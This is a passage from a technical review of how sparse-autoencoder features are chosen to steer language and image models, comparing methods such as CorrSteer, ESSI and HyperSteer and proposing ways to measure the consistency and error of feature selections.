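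For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and counted the feature as predicting the tag if that share was above a threshold τ. This gives counts of posts with both the feature and the tag (TP), the feature but not the tag (FP), and the tag but not the feature (FN). The ordinary F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which equals Rolling's measure of agreement between indexers.

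Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is, so it can't fairly compare a match for a common tag with a match for a rare one. Jørgensen and Hansen used a calibrated version:

F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + w · FP + FN)

w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

Here π is the share of posts that have the tag, and π₀ is a reference share, which they set to 0.001 for all tags. The result is the F1 score the feature would get if the tag's share were π₀. They used whichever τ gave the highest score.

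With π₀ this low, false positives reduce the score sharply. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts have a tag, and a feature is active enough on 120 of those and on 49 untagged posts. Ordinary F1 is 0.65, but w is about 20, so the calibrated score is 0.18. With 5 false positives instead of 49, the calibrated score would be 0.57.

The researchers think this works because people often leave out tags for side topics. A post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without having that tag. A heavy penalty on false positives favors a higher τ, so the feature has to be active on much of the post before it counts. In a later run, though, ordinary F1 also seemed to work well once they excluded more of the rare tags, so the calibration may matter less than they first thought.

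They then narrowed the list by dropping tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then keeping the 50 feature-tag pairs with the highest calibrated scores. For each pair, they generated answers to 20 instructions at every strength, using some of the answers to choose a strength and the rest to score it. AxBench had also chosen a strength for each concept, so tuning strengths separately can't fully explain the better results.

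On several forums, the average steering score was about the same as LoRA's in AxBench and well above that of random features with Neuronpedia labels, but prompting still did better. Steering came close to prompting on the concept rating alone, so most of the gap was in fluency and in answering the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a finished product.

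Some of the improvement comes from the tags being simpler concepts, since prompting also scored higher on them than on Neuronpedia's labels. But the pipeline also seems to have found better features. When the researchers used Neuronpedia's labels for the selected features instead, those features still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter, which generally made only a modest difference.

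### Good matches for some concepts

The success of the tags seems to conflict with AxBench, where the feature that best detected a concept steered no better than the one whose label matched it. The studies differ in several ways, but it probably matters a great deal that Wu and colleagues had to choose a feature for each of their 500 concepts, however poor the best match was, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the tags with excellent matches.

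Fifty pairs from each of 11 forums make 550 pairs per layer, which cover at most 0.4% of a dictionary of 131,000 features. The pairs are good evidence that some concepts have features that steer well, but they don't show how likely an arbitrary request is to have such a feature. Estimating that would require writing the list of requests first and counting every failure, including requests with no matching feature.

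The tags are also almost all topics, and inserting a topic into an answer raises its AxBench score. With a feature for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning to drink responsibly. With one for dinosaurs, it suggested dinosaur names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. Both answers scored 1.5 out of 2. A request like "be more encouraging to beginners" is about tone, and forum tags would rarely mark posts as encouraging. The same method might work with texts tagged for tone, but these results don't include any such texts.

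The judge also made the opposite mistake, scoring some outputs too low. A feature for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and one for ornithology made it describe Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" in a biography. Both outputs got 0 for the concept. Errors like these would make steering look worse than it is, although a small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the judge was biased toward any method.

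The method may not transfer easily between models either. Jørgensen and Hansen tried it on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models Auto Steer uses, but with a different public set of dictionaries, and could not steer the model well.

### How many features to choose

All the tests so far steered with a single feature, but pipelines often return several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tested sets of 100 to 1,500 features on three tasks: making text more positive or negative, making it less toxic, and getting a model to follow a supplied document that contradicts what it learned in training. Four methods ranked the features by how their activity differed between desired and undesired outputs. As the sets grew, success generally rose quickly at first and then leveled off or fell.

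The order of the ranking was also unreliable. The researchers kept the top 50 features, drew another 50 at random from those ranked 51 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of these sets beat the original top 100. With that many attempts, a few would probably do so by chance, so this is weak evidence that a pipeline could find a better set in advance. It does show that the exact membership may matter little. On average, such a set shares 75 of its features with the top 100, an overlap of only 60% on Hooper's measure, so two runs could differ that much and still steer about equally well.

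The proposed method keeps the number of selected features the same but fills some of the places with neighbors, which are features whose directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones. This is meant to recover a concept that the dictionary has split into several features. The method gives less similar neighbors less strength to limit noise. It raised the success rate by an average of about 1.4 percentage points across two models, three tasks and four ranking methods, with gains ranging from almost zero to 4.5 points. Simply selecting ten times as many features lowered success on the toxicity task by one to three points.

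Features with similar directions don't always have similar labels. A feature labeled for anger had a neighbor labeled for profanity, which makes sense for the toxicity task. But a feature labeled for differing values in relationships had neighbors much closer in direction that were labeled for women's health in the workplace and for programming errors. Either the labels are wrong or the directions are close for some reason other than shared meaning, so a pipeline shouldn't add neighboring features without testing them.

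Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for small sets in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. They also tried to get a model to follow a supplied document, starting with a method that can select more than 50 features in a single layer. When they steered Gemma 2 9B with each feature separately, a few features each corrected more answers than the whole set did. In one layer, the most useful feature ranked fairly low. A tool that took only the top few would have missed it, and one that took enough to include it would have added many weak features.

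They attribute this to features affecting one another. A strong feature may depend on features in earlier layers, which may also activate others that have little effect on the answer. All of them are more active when the model behaves as desired, so ranking them by activity doesn't separate them.

To find the important ones, Zhang and colleagues raised each candidate separately. For each layer from the candidate's own onward, they recorded the five features whose activity increased most. They drew an arrow from the candidate to each of these features, then favored features with many incoming arrows. They also tested the favored features individually to find the layer where steering worked best, and kept those from that layer and earlier ones. The patterns were stable with as few as ten examples. On Gemma, the final set had eight features and worked better than any one of them alone. Across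 three models and two datasets, accuracy was 18% higher on average than with the best other method that steers many features at once.

The results don't establish a best number of features. One study used hundreds and the other used eight, with different models and ways of choosing strengths. Both suggest that a pipeline should test each feature and add it only if it improves the result, rather than rely on its ranking. In both studies, researchers could easily score success over many examples. For a request like "be more encouraging to beginners", the pipeline would first need test prompts and a judge to measure whether adding another feature helped.

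Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that features can do damage together that they don't do separately. The pipeline could therefore start with the best single feature, test the whole selection after each addition, and stop before the extra features make the answers worse.

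## Choosing from marked examples, and steering without a dictionary

A tag on a forum post covers the whole post, including any parts unrelated to the topic. ESSI, Baker's method for image generators, uses marks that show where the concept appears in each example, and it doesn't need feature labels. HyperSteer, a method for language models, doesn't need features at all, because a trained network converts the request into a steering direction.

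### Marking where the concept appears

Baker used SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates images from text, and a public dictionary of 5,120 features for one of its layers. To find features for horses, the method generates 25 images from prompts such as "a horse in the jungle". A segmentation model, which outlines objects in pictures, then marks the patches of each image that show the horse.

The method ranks features by how much more active they are on horses than on 19 other objects, counting only the marked patches. If μᵢ is the average activity of feature i on those patches, then

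score(i) = μᵢ(horses) / Σⱼ μⱼ(horses) − μᵢ(others) / Σⱼ μⱼ(others)

where each sum runs over all the features. A feature that accounts for 6% of the total activity on horses and 1% on the other objects scores 0.05.

The next step is to choose how many of the top-ranked features to keep. A simple classifier first learns to tell horse patches from background patches, using all the features. The method then looks for the smallest number of top features, up to 64, that gives a classifier at least 95% of the full classifier's accuracy on held-out images. If the full classifier is right 90% of the time, the smaller one has to be right at least 85.5% of the time. A binary search finds the smallest number of features in a few tries, assuming that adding features never lowers accuracy.

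In this step the horse and the background come from the same image, so they share a prompt and a style, and the classifier can't use either to tell them apart. This avoids many of the accidental differences that arise when a model writes two separate sets of examples. The same step would be harder with tone. Someone could mark the encouraging sentences in a reply, but encouragement often runs through the whole reply, which leaves no background for comparison.

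### Setting the strength without making images

Researchers usually find a good steering strength by generating output at many strengths and scoring it. Baker's method uses stored activity instead. A second classifier learns to recognize horses from the model's full activity, so it can detect them even through features the method didn't select. For removal, the method picks the weakest setting at which the classifier recognizes at most 5% of the horse patches it recognized before. For insertion, it picks the weakest setting at which the classifier labels 95% of patches showing other objects as horses.

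Choosing features this way takes about 28 trillion arithmetic operations per concept, and setting the strength adds very little. SAeUron, an earlier method that searches for features and strength together by generating images, takes about 9,000 times as many operations.

However, the classifier checks only one layer, and later layers or the prompt can restore the concept. This probably happened with birds. At the automatic strength, the removal score was 0.51, barely above the roughly 0.5 that unchanged images would score. At a strength found by generating images, the same features scored 0.995. The features were good and only the strength was wrong. The main test of Auto Steer couldn't distinguish bad features from a wrong strength.

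### Removal and insertion over 20 objects

To test removal, Baker generated 1,000 images, one for each combination of 20 objects and 50 art styles, and tried to remove each object in turn. The removal score is the average of how often the unwanted object disappeared and how often a classifier still recognized the other objects.

The insertion score divides the change in the classifier's score for the wanted object by the average change in its scores for the other 19. A value of 1 means the edit affected the wanted object no more than the others on average. The insertion score doesn't account for the direction of the change, so an edit that made the object less recognizable could also score high.

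| Method | Removal, automatic strength | Removal, searched strength | Insertion, automatic strength | Insertion, searched strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.99 | 2.64 |
| SAeUron | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.59 | 2.48 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.48 | 2.52 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.86 | 1.88 |
| CASL | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Adaptive thresholding trains a series of classifiers and drops the least useful features each time. Optimal sparse probing looks for the small set of features that works best together. CASL, which trains a separate map from features to edits, did no better at removal than leaving the images unedited, though its developers had tested it on faces and with a different image generator.

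SAeUron beat ESSI at removal, whether the strength was automatic or searched. With automatic strength, ESSI also lost to SAeUron and adaptive thresholding at insertion. ESSI's best results, including the highest insertion score in the table, used the searched strength, which requires generating images. The search raises ESSI's compute to about 31 quadrillion operations, only about eight times less than SAeUron's. All the results come from a single random seed, so small differences between methods may not replicate.

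### Whether the same features can remove and insert

With strengths chosen by search, ESSI's features did reasonably well on both of Baker's tests for 10 of the 20 objects, using thresholds of 0.9 for removal and 1.5 for insertion. Results for cats, dogs and statues were among the best.

For five others (fish, frogs, jellyfish, rabbits and sandwiches), removal worked well but the insertion score was about 1 or lower. Frogs had a perfect removal score and an insertion score of 1.0. The model may need these features to draw a frog, but they may not be enough to produce one. The remaining five objects fell short on removal, but four of them had insertion scores above 2.3. For humans, the removal score was 0.51 and the insertion score was 2.6. The removal edit hardly changed the images, so a different edit with the same features might have worked.

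A steering pipeline should therefore test features on the task the user wants. Raising a feature won't necessarily make replies more encouraging, even if removing it makes them less so.

The scores also suggest how often different methods choose the same features. ESSI and adaptive thresholding have identical insertion scores for nine of the 20 objects, however the strength was set, which would be very unlikely unless they had selected the same features. ESSI and SAeUron match in this way for only three. All three methods used the same dictionary and example images, so the differences come from how each one ranks features and decides how many to keep. Many of the selections that don't match exactly may still partly overlap.

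### Searching pictures instead of labels

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets users without marked examples search for a feature by typing a request. For each feature, the researchers collected the 64 image patches that activated it most, each from a different image. They averaged the patches' embeddings from SigLIP 2, a model that computes comparable embeddings for images and text. The search returns the feature whose average embedding is closest to the request's embedding.

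A request like "red dress" can easily return a feature for dresses. A contrastive search subtracts the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and searches with the remainder. It changed the target more than searching with the full request in all 45 comparisons, which covered 15 dictionaries in each of three image generators. On average, the single feature it selected achieved 79%, 69% and 82% of the gain from a direction computed using the desired image in the three generators. The contrastive search wasn't consistently better at leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

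These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used SigLIP 2 both to choose the features and to score the results, and they picked the strength with the highest score for each image. The search also misses any feature that was active on fewer than 64 of the 10,000 images, which left only 373 of 18,432 features in one dictionary.

The same subtraction might help a search of text labels. A search for "encouraging replies to beginners" could return features for tutorials, and subtracting "replies to beginners" would put more weight on encouragement. The pipeline would still need another way to limit the change to beginners.

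### Selecting by results

*CorrSteer* uses the model's own answers as examples, each marked by whether it succeeded. It records how active each feature is while the model writes, then correlates that activity with success. The main version keeps the feature with the highest correlation in each layer and sets its strength to its average activity on successful answers. Another version also tests the features and drops those that don't help.

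On MMLU exam questions, the main version raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%, almost the same as fine-tuning. It changed 879 answers, while fine-tuning changed 2,724, according to the *CorrSteer* project page. About 21% of its changes made an answer wrong, compared with 41% for fine-tuning.

Results varied much more on other tasks. The tested version raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 47% to 66% on average, but with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points over five runs. The main version lowered accuracy on math problems from 54% to 40%, with an even larger spread. A single run of either version could therefore be misleading.

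The choice of examples can also hide a side effect. In one run at the default strength, refusals of harmful requests rose from 46% to 60%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 2% to 22%. If all the examples are harmful requests, a feature for recognizing harm and a feature for refusing anything can correlate equally with success, and only harmless examples would distinguish them.

Using this method for encouragement would require many rated replies, since results on the exam questions leveled off at around 4,000 samples. The raters would also have to decide what counts as encouraging. If they gave high ratings to praise and ignored patient explanation, the method would select features for praise and miss those for patient explanation. Marked examples avoid the problem of matching a user's words to a label, but someone still has to decide what the request means when choosing or rating the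 examples.

### A network that writes the steering direction

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, trained a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces values for another network to use. Theirs reads a written request and outputs a direction to add to the model's activity at one layer. If s is the request and p is the user's prompt, then

x′ = x + H(s, p)

The hypernetwork H starts as a copy of the model being steered, with some later layers removed. In the best version, it also takes the model's activity on the user's prompt as input. Training changes only the hypernetwork, to make the steered model more likely to produce replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit each request.

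Sun and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 requests, each paired with 72 instructions, and tested it on 500 of those requests and 500 new ones. The table gives AxBench steering scores, which run from 0 to 2. Two of the methods need training or a matching feature for each request, so they have no scores on the new requests.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, seen | Gemma 2 2B, new | Gemma 2 9B, seen | Gemma 2 9B, new |
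|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, reads request and prompt | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer, reads request only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Direction trained for each request | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| Dictionary feature with matching label | 0.151 | – | 0.191 | – |

On new requests, HyperSteer scored 80% to 86% as high as prompting and several times higher than a dictionary feature chosen by its label. It also scored much higher than the features Arad and colleagues filtered by output score, which reached about 0.55 at the same layer of the 9B model, though a different judge graded them.

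Sun and colleagues trained versions of HyperSteer on anywhere from 10 requests to the full 16,000. Performance on new requests rose substantially, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training requests. Each tenfold increase improved performance by about the same amount, so another gain of that size would take 160,000 requests. The training compute per request falls as the number of requests grows. By their fitted curve, HyperSteer needs less compute than training a separate direction for each request once there are a little under 300 requests.

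The "new" requests are new only in a narrow sense, because all the requests came from the labels of a Gemma dictionary, such as "references to Java interfaces and their implementations" and "phrases related to employment contracts and compensation specifics". Dictionaries contain many near-duplicates, so some of the new requests may closely resemble ones used in training. None of this tests a request like "be more encouraging to beginners", which concerns manner and applies only to some users. Sun and colleagues recommend collecting requests from people instead.

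The version that reads the prompt could in principle learn to steer only when the user is a beginner. But its current training replies always include the requested concept, so it would need examples in which the user is an expert and the right choice is not to steer.

### HyperSteer in a broader evaluation

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) went beyond AxBench's ratings of fluency and relevance to the instruction by comparing 23 methods on 11 side effects, including changes in exam accuracy, math, social bias and refusals. No method that steers a model's internal activity expressed the requested concepts more strongly than the main prompting method without also causing more side effects on average. This held for both Gemma models, and changing the weight given to each side effect rarely changed the result.

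The next table compares HyperSteer with that prompting method on 50 concepts, relative to the unsteered model. Judges rated each quality from 0 to 2. The last column averages results for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Model and method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
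| 2B, HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 9B, HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

On the larger model, HyperSteer's answers expressed the concept more strongly than prompting's did, but they lost more than ten times as much relevance. In other languages, the answers still expressed the concept but were even less relevant to the question.

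These results don't test new requests, because Yang and colleagues trained HyperSteer on the same 500 concepts they used for testing. They also used a hypernetwork with only four layers, which probably made little difference for requests it was trained on. In a small test by Sun and colleagues, reducing the layers from 20 to four lowered the score from 0.733 to 0.713 on requests used in training and from 0.623 to 0.597 on new ones.

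Yang and colleagues also measured how much the choice of examples matters. They gave each method five different samples of 24 examples per concept and recorded how much the steering score improved. On the 2B model, picking the dictionary feature that best detected the concept improved the score by only 0.009 on average, while the standard deviation between samples was ten times as large, at 0.090. HyperSteer had a similar standard deviation of 0.092 but a much larger average gain of 0.251. The prompting method doesn't use these examples, so its score didn't vary with them.

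### What a readable selection is worth

A person can read a list of selected features. If a request for encouragement returns a feature for sarcastic praise or mathematical notation, the user can remove it and keep the rest. HyperSteer returns a direction, which is a long row of unlabeled numbers. Its best version produces a different direction for each prompt, so there is no single selection to check. Someone could look for the dictionary features closest to each direction, but those would describe it only approximately.

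The list is less useful than it appears, because labels are an unreliable guide to what steering does. Users can catch obvious mistakes by reading the list, and more by checking the texts or image patches behind each feature. But they still have to read some steered replies to know whether the selection works, and they can do that just as well with HyperSteer.

Someone who only wants more encouraging replies therefore loses little by giving up the list, and gains a much higher steering score. But prompting scores higher still on new requests, and the prompt is readable. HyperSteer makes more sense where prompts are unreliable. Sun and colleagues give the examples of users who get around instructions and models that forget them. The list matters more to someone who has to explain why a model's behavior changed, or who wants to undo one part of the change and keep the rest.

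A developer who prefers the list could still use HyperSteer as a check. If HyperSteer's direction makes replies more encouraging and the selected features don't, the model can be steered toward that behavior at that layer, so the problem must be the selected features, their strengths or the dictionary.

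## How to measure error in a feature selection

Most of the tests described so far tried one selection per request, so they can't show how often a pipeline would choose the same features again. To measure consistency and mapping error in one experiment, a team could collect about 100 requests from people who haven't seen the dictionary. Some should be about topics and some about tone, and a few should ask for behavior that probably has no feature. The team would write 20 test prompts for each request, then run the pipeline repeatedly, changing one thing at a time.

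| What the team changes | What it takes care to keep the same |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so only the selecting model's randomness varies | Everything |
| The wording of the request | The behavior the user wants |
| The model that writes the feature labels | The texts that model reads for each feature |
| The dictionary | The layer and the training data |
| The layer | The design and size of the dictionary |

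Reruns of the unchanged request provide the baseline, because the selecting model's randomness affects every other comparison too. Ten reruns give 45 pairs to average. Suppose reruns overlap by 60% on Hooper's measure and selections from reworded requests overlap by 45%. Rewording then accounts for only 15 of the 55 points of disagreement.

To vary the wording, the team could show several people the same two replies, one curt and one warm, and have each person ask for the difference in their own words. A model could also write the paraphrases, but one model's paraphrases may be similar to each other. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of what makes label scores vary, used three model-written paraphrases of each label and recommends a follow-up with paraphrases from a structurally different model.

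### Features, direction and behavior

Two selections can match in their features, in the combined direction in which those features push the model, or in the resulting behavior. A team should measure all three kinds of match.

The overlap between two selections means little unless we know how many features the pipeline could have chosen from. Two random sets of 20 from a dictionary of 65,536 share 20 × 20 / 65,536, or about 0.006 features on average, so even one shared feature is unlikely to be a coincidence. But many pipelines search the labels first and give a language model a shortlist. If the model picks 20 features at random from the same shortlist of 50 in each run, two runs share 20 × 20 / 50 = 8 features on average, which is 25% on Hooper's measure.

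Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two sets of 20 features from the same shortlist of 50, kappa is (shared − 8) / (20 − 8), where 8 is the overlap expected by chance. Two runs that share 12 features score 43% on Hooper's measure but have a kappa of 0.33. Hooper's measure describes the whole pipeline, including a search that returns the same shortlist every time, while kappa describes the model's final choice.

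For features in one layer, the combined direction is the sum of the selected directions, each multiplied by its strength:

v = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …

The team can compare two selections by the cosine of the angle between their combined directions. Suppose one run picks two features at right angles, and another run picks a near-duplicate of each, with a cosine of 0.9 to the original and 0 to the other. At equal strengths, the combined directions also have a cosine of 0.9, even though the runs share no features. If both runs instead pick the original two features, but one uses strengths of 1 and 0.2 and the other uses 0.2 and 1, the cosine is only 0.38. The cosine doesn't measure the overall size of the change, so the team should also compare the lengths of the two directions.

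To compare behavior, the team steers the model with each selection on the same prompts, and a judge marks each output as pass or fail. Suppose that on 100 prompts, both selections pass on 60, both fail on 20, and each passes alone on 10. They agree on 80% of prompts. But each passes 70% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

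A lower percentage can indicate better agreement when there are more categories. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently sorted features into three categories by how their inputs related to their outputs. They agreed on 70% of the features but would have agreed on only about 29% by chance, so kappa was 0.58.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly everything passes. If both selections pass on 85 prompts, both fail on 5, and each is the only one to pass on another 5, they agree on 90% of prompts but kappa is 0.44. The team should publish the four counts as well. It should also run one selection twice on the same prompts, because the model samples its words, so even identical selections won't produce a kappa of 1.

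### Different features with the same effect

Near-duplicates aren't the only way for selections with no features in common to act alike. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that later layers largely ignore many directions. If J describes how small changes in activity alter the scores for the next token, and v₀ is a direction with Jv₀ = 0, then

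J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding v₀ changes the direction without changing the output, at least while the steering is weak enough for this linear formula to hold.

They tested the idea on five traits, including politeness and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For each trait, they computed one direction from the average difference between contrasting prompts and another from the main axis along which activity on those prompts varied. The cosine between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores of outputs steered with one direction never differed from those steered with the other by more than 0.26 standard deviations.

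The most extreme pair is the least convincing because its two directions point partly opposite ways, so they should push sentiment in opposite directions. Their similar scores may mean that neither had much effect. A team can check this by also scoring the unsteered model.

When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random direction at right angles to the steering direction, Qwen's next-token scores shifted 85% to 105% as much as they had under steering itself. The researchers point out that replacing the steering direction with a random one shifted the scores more. But replacing it with a random direction of the same length is also a change about 1.41 times as large, so size alone would predict that adding a direction shifts the scores roughly 0.71 times as much as replacing one. Qwen's five ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which is better evidence that the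 model is partly insensitive to the added direction.

Two feature selections can get similar scores on the requested trait but change the text in different ways. Testing accuracy, coherence and performance on unrelated tasks would detect some of these differences.

Selections for different requests can also have similar effects on behavior. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), directions for five traits, including autonomy and deference, were nearly at right angles (the largest cosine was 0.086), but they shifted behavior along a shared axis of agency. A team should therefore check how well selections for unrelated requests agree on behavior. If they agree as well as two selections for the same request, the agreement is weak evidence that the pipeline translated the request correctly.

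### Changing the labels

New labels can change the selection only if the pipeline uses labels, so they should not affect a pipeline like Auto Steer's, which compares feature activity on example texts. For pipelines that do use labels, the new labeling model must be given the same texts as the old one. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* gave Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini the same ten texts per feature and used the same model to score both sets of labels.

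Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude and from a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored about the same, but this doesn't show that the labels were similar. Two labels can predict a feature's activity equally well and still match different requests. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) compares labels more directly. It has a language model judge whether two independent labels name the same feature, name different features, or are compatible because one is narrower or both are partly right. The model can also mark a label as uninformative.

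*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from three models for each of 16,384 features in Gemma 2 9B. Three interpretability experts then reviewed these labels and the texts that activated each feature to judge whether the labels were adequate and, if not, what had gone wrong. Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. The experts differed mainly in how strictly they judged whether a feature had a clear pattern.

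A classifier extended each expert's judgments to the full dictionary. It estimated that 45% to 51% of the features had adequate labels and that 43% to 46% were active on texts with nothing in common. The classifier was unreliable on individual features, but for all three experts, features with no pattern far outnumbered mistakes by the labeling models. A new labeling model can't fix these features. It would probably just give them different misleading labels, which a search could match to different requests.

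Even an accurate label can fit several features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labeled by hand in two models. The features had 235 distinct labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. On average, a label left as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely features. If a pipeline chose among seven such features at random, two runs would pick the same one about one time in seven.

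McCann expects automatic labels to be worse, but there is little evidence for this. The most common labels in this collection are nearly all about grammatical number and gender, so its features are probably more alike than those in a random sample. Many of the features also come from different layers, so a search within one layer would find fewer duplicates. Automatic labels are often longer, which should make exact duplicates rarer, but not near-duplicates.

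### Changing the dictionary or the layer

The same feature number can refer to different features in different dictionaries, so the team first has to match the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the features of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

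One study compared dictionaries that had the same design and saw the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small model, and two of 131,000 features shared 30% for Llama 3 8B. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had accurate labels, so a single dictionary can lack an understandable feature that another training run would have found.

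These figures imply a limit on how well selections from two dictionaries can agree. If 30% of features have a counterpart, a typical selection of 20 includes six that could match, and the highest possible overlap on Hooper's measure is 6/34, or 18%.

The limit may be less severe for the features a pipeline tends to choose. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries, though their matching rule was looser because it compared only decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared almost every time and 10% almost never. Labels for unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones, and removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.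 A request about tone is more likely to need features for a phrase or a broad meaning than for a substring, so those features may be stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different dictionaries cover largely the same region of the model's activity. Each dictionary seems to divide that region differently. Selections from two dictionaries could therefore combine different features into a similar direction, in which case their cosine would be high even though their feature overlap was low.

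Stability also depends on the dictionary's design. An older design that penalizes activity had almost no unstable features in GPT-2, though its reconstructions were somewhat less accurate. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, report a consistency of 0.80 with suitable design choices. That number is an average similarity between matched features, so it isn't comparable with the 30% and 42% above. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.4.

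A dictionary can perform well without having reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens had nearly the same reconstruction quality as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of features matched under the rule that Paulo and Belrose used. At 50 million tokens, 29% matched. The rule needs its 0.7 cosine threshold because the algorithm has to give every feature a partner, even a poor one. In one pair with a middling cosine, it matched a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

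Changing the layer is harder to interpret because the same direction can have a different effect in another layer. The only fair way to compare selections across layers is by the behavior they produce. The strength also needs retuning. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that the distance between a feature's direction and its neighbors partly predicts how much strength the feature needs. The prediction weakened in deep layers, where getting an effect took more strength than their experiment allowed.

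### Wrong features or the limits of steering

A pipeline can fail because it picked the wrong features or because no selection would have worked. To find out which happened, the team needs to test other selections and a prompt on the same requests. The invented figures below show the share of replies that a judge accepts as coherent, relevant and consistent with the request.

| Condition | Replies that pass |
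|---|---|
| No steering | 10% |
| Random features | 12% |
| The pipeline's selection | 35% |
| Best selection found from labeled data | 60% |
| Request in the prompt | 85% |

The pipeline achieves (35 − 12) / (60 − 12), or 48%, of the best selection's improvement over random features. The 25 points between the pipeline and the best selection are mapping error. Another 25 points separate the best selection from the prompt. This gap reflects the limits of the dictionary and of steering, which choosing better features from the same dictionary probably couldn't overcome.

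The comparison is fair only if every steered condition uses the same number of features and gets the same amount of strength tuning. Random features are an easy baseline to beat, so the team should also test the features the pipeline selects for a different request.

To find the best selection, the team could rank features by their activity on labeled texts, steer with each of the top 200 separately, and build up a set from those that help. It has to use different prompts for the search and the final test.

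The result still isn't a true upper bound. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found that the top-ranked features aren't always the best for steering, so an untried selection may do better. The measured mapping error is therefore a minimum, and some of the apparent limit of steering may also be mapping error. If the pipeline's own selection scores highest for a request, the team should use it as the best selection for that request.

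If the prompt works for a given request but the best selection does no better than random features, the dictionary probably lacks a usable feature. If the prompt also fails, the request may be unclear or the judge may be marking it wrongly.

### Useful features that the pipeline missed

Recall is the share of all useful features that the pipeline selected. Calculating it exactly would mean steering with each of 65,536 features. At 20 prompts per feature, that is about 1.3 million outputs per request. Researchers who test search engines have the same problem with large collections of documents. One solution is to pool the results of several methods and have people judge only the pool.

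Here, the pool could combine the top features from a label search, activity on examples and every run of the pipeline. The team would steer with each feature separately and count it as useful if it raised the pass rate by an amount fixed in advance. Suppose 15 of the 120 features in the pool are useful, and the pipeline selected 20 features, including six of the useful ones. Its precision is 6/20, or 30%, and its recall is 6/15, or 40%.

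That recall is too high if every method missed the same features. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes a 1985 test in which lawyers kept requesting searches of 40,000 documents for a lawsuit until they thought they had found enough. Of the documents retrieved, 79% were relevant, but samples from the rest of the collection showed that the searches had found only 20% of all the relevant documents.

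The team should also sample features from outside the pool. If one of 500 random features turned out to be useful, that rate would imply about 131 more in the dictionary, and estimated recall would fall from 40% to about 4%. A single hit is very weak evidence for the exact number, but it would show that the pool was incomplete.

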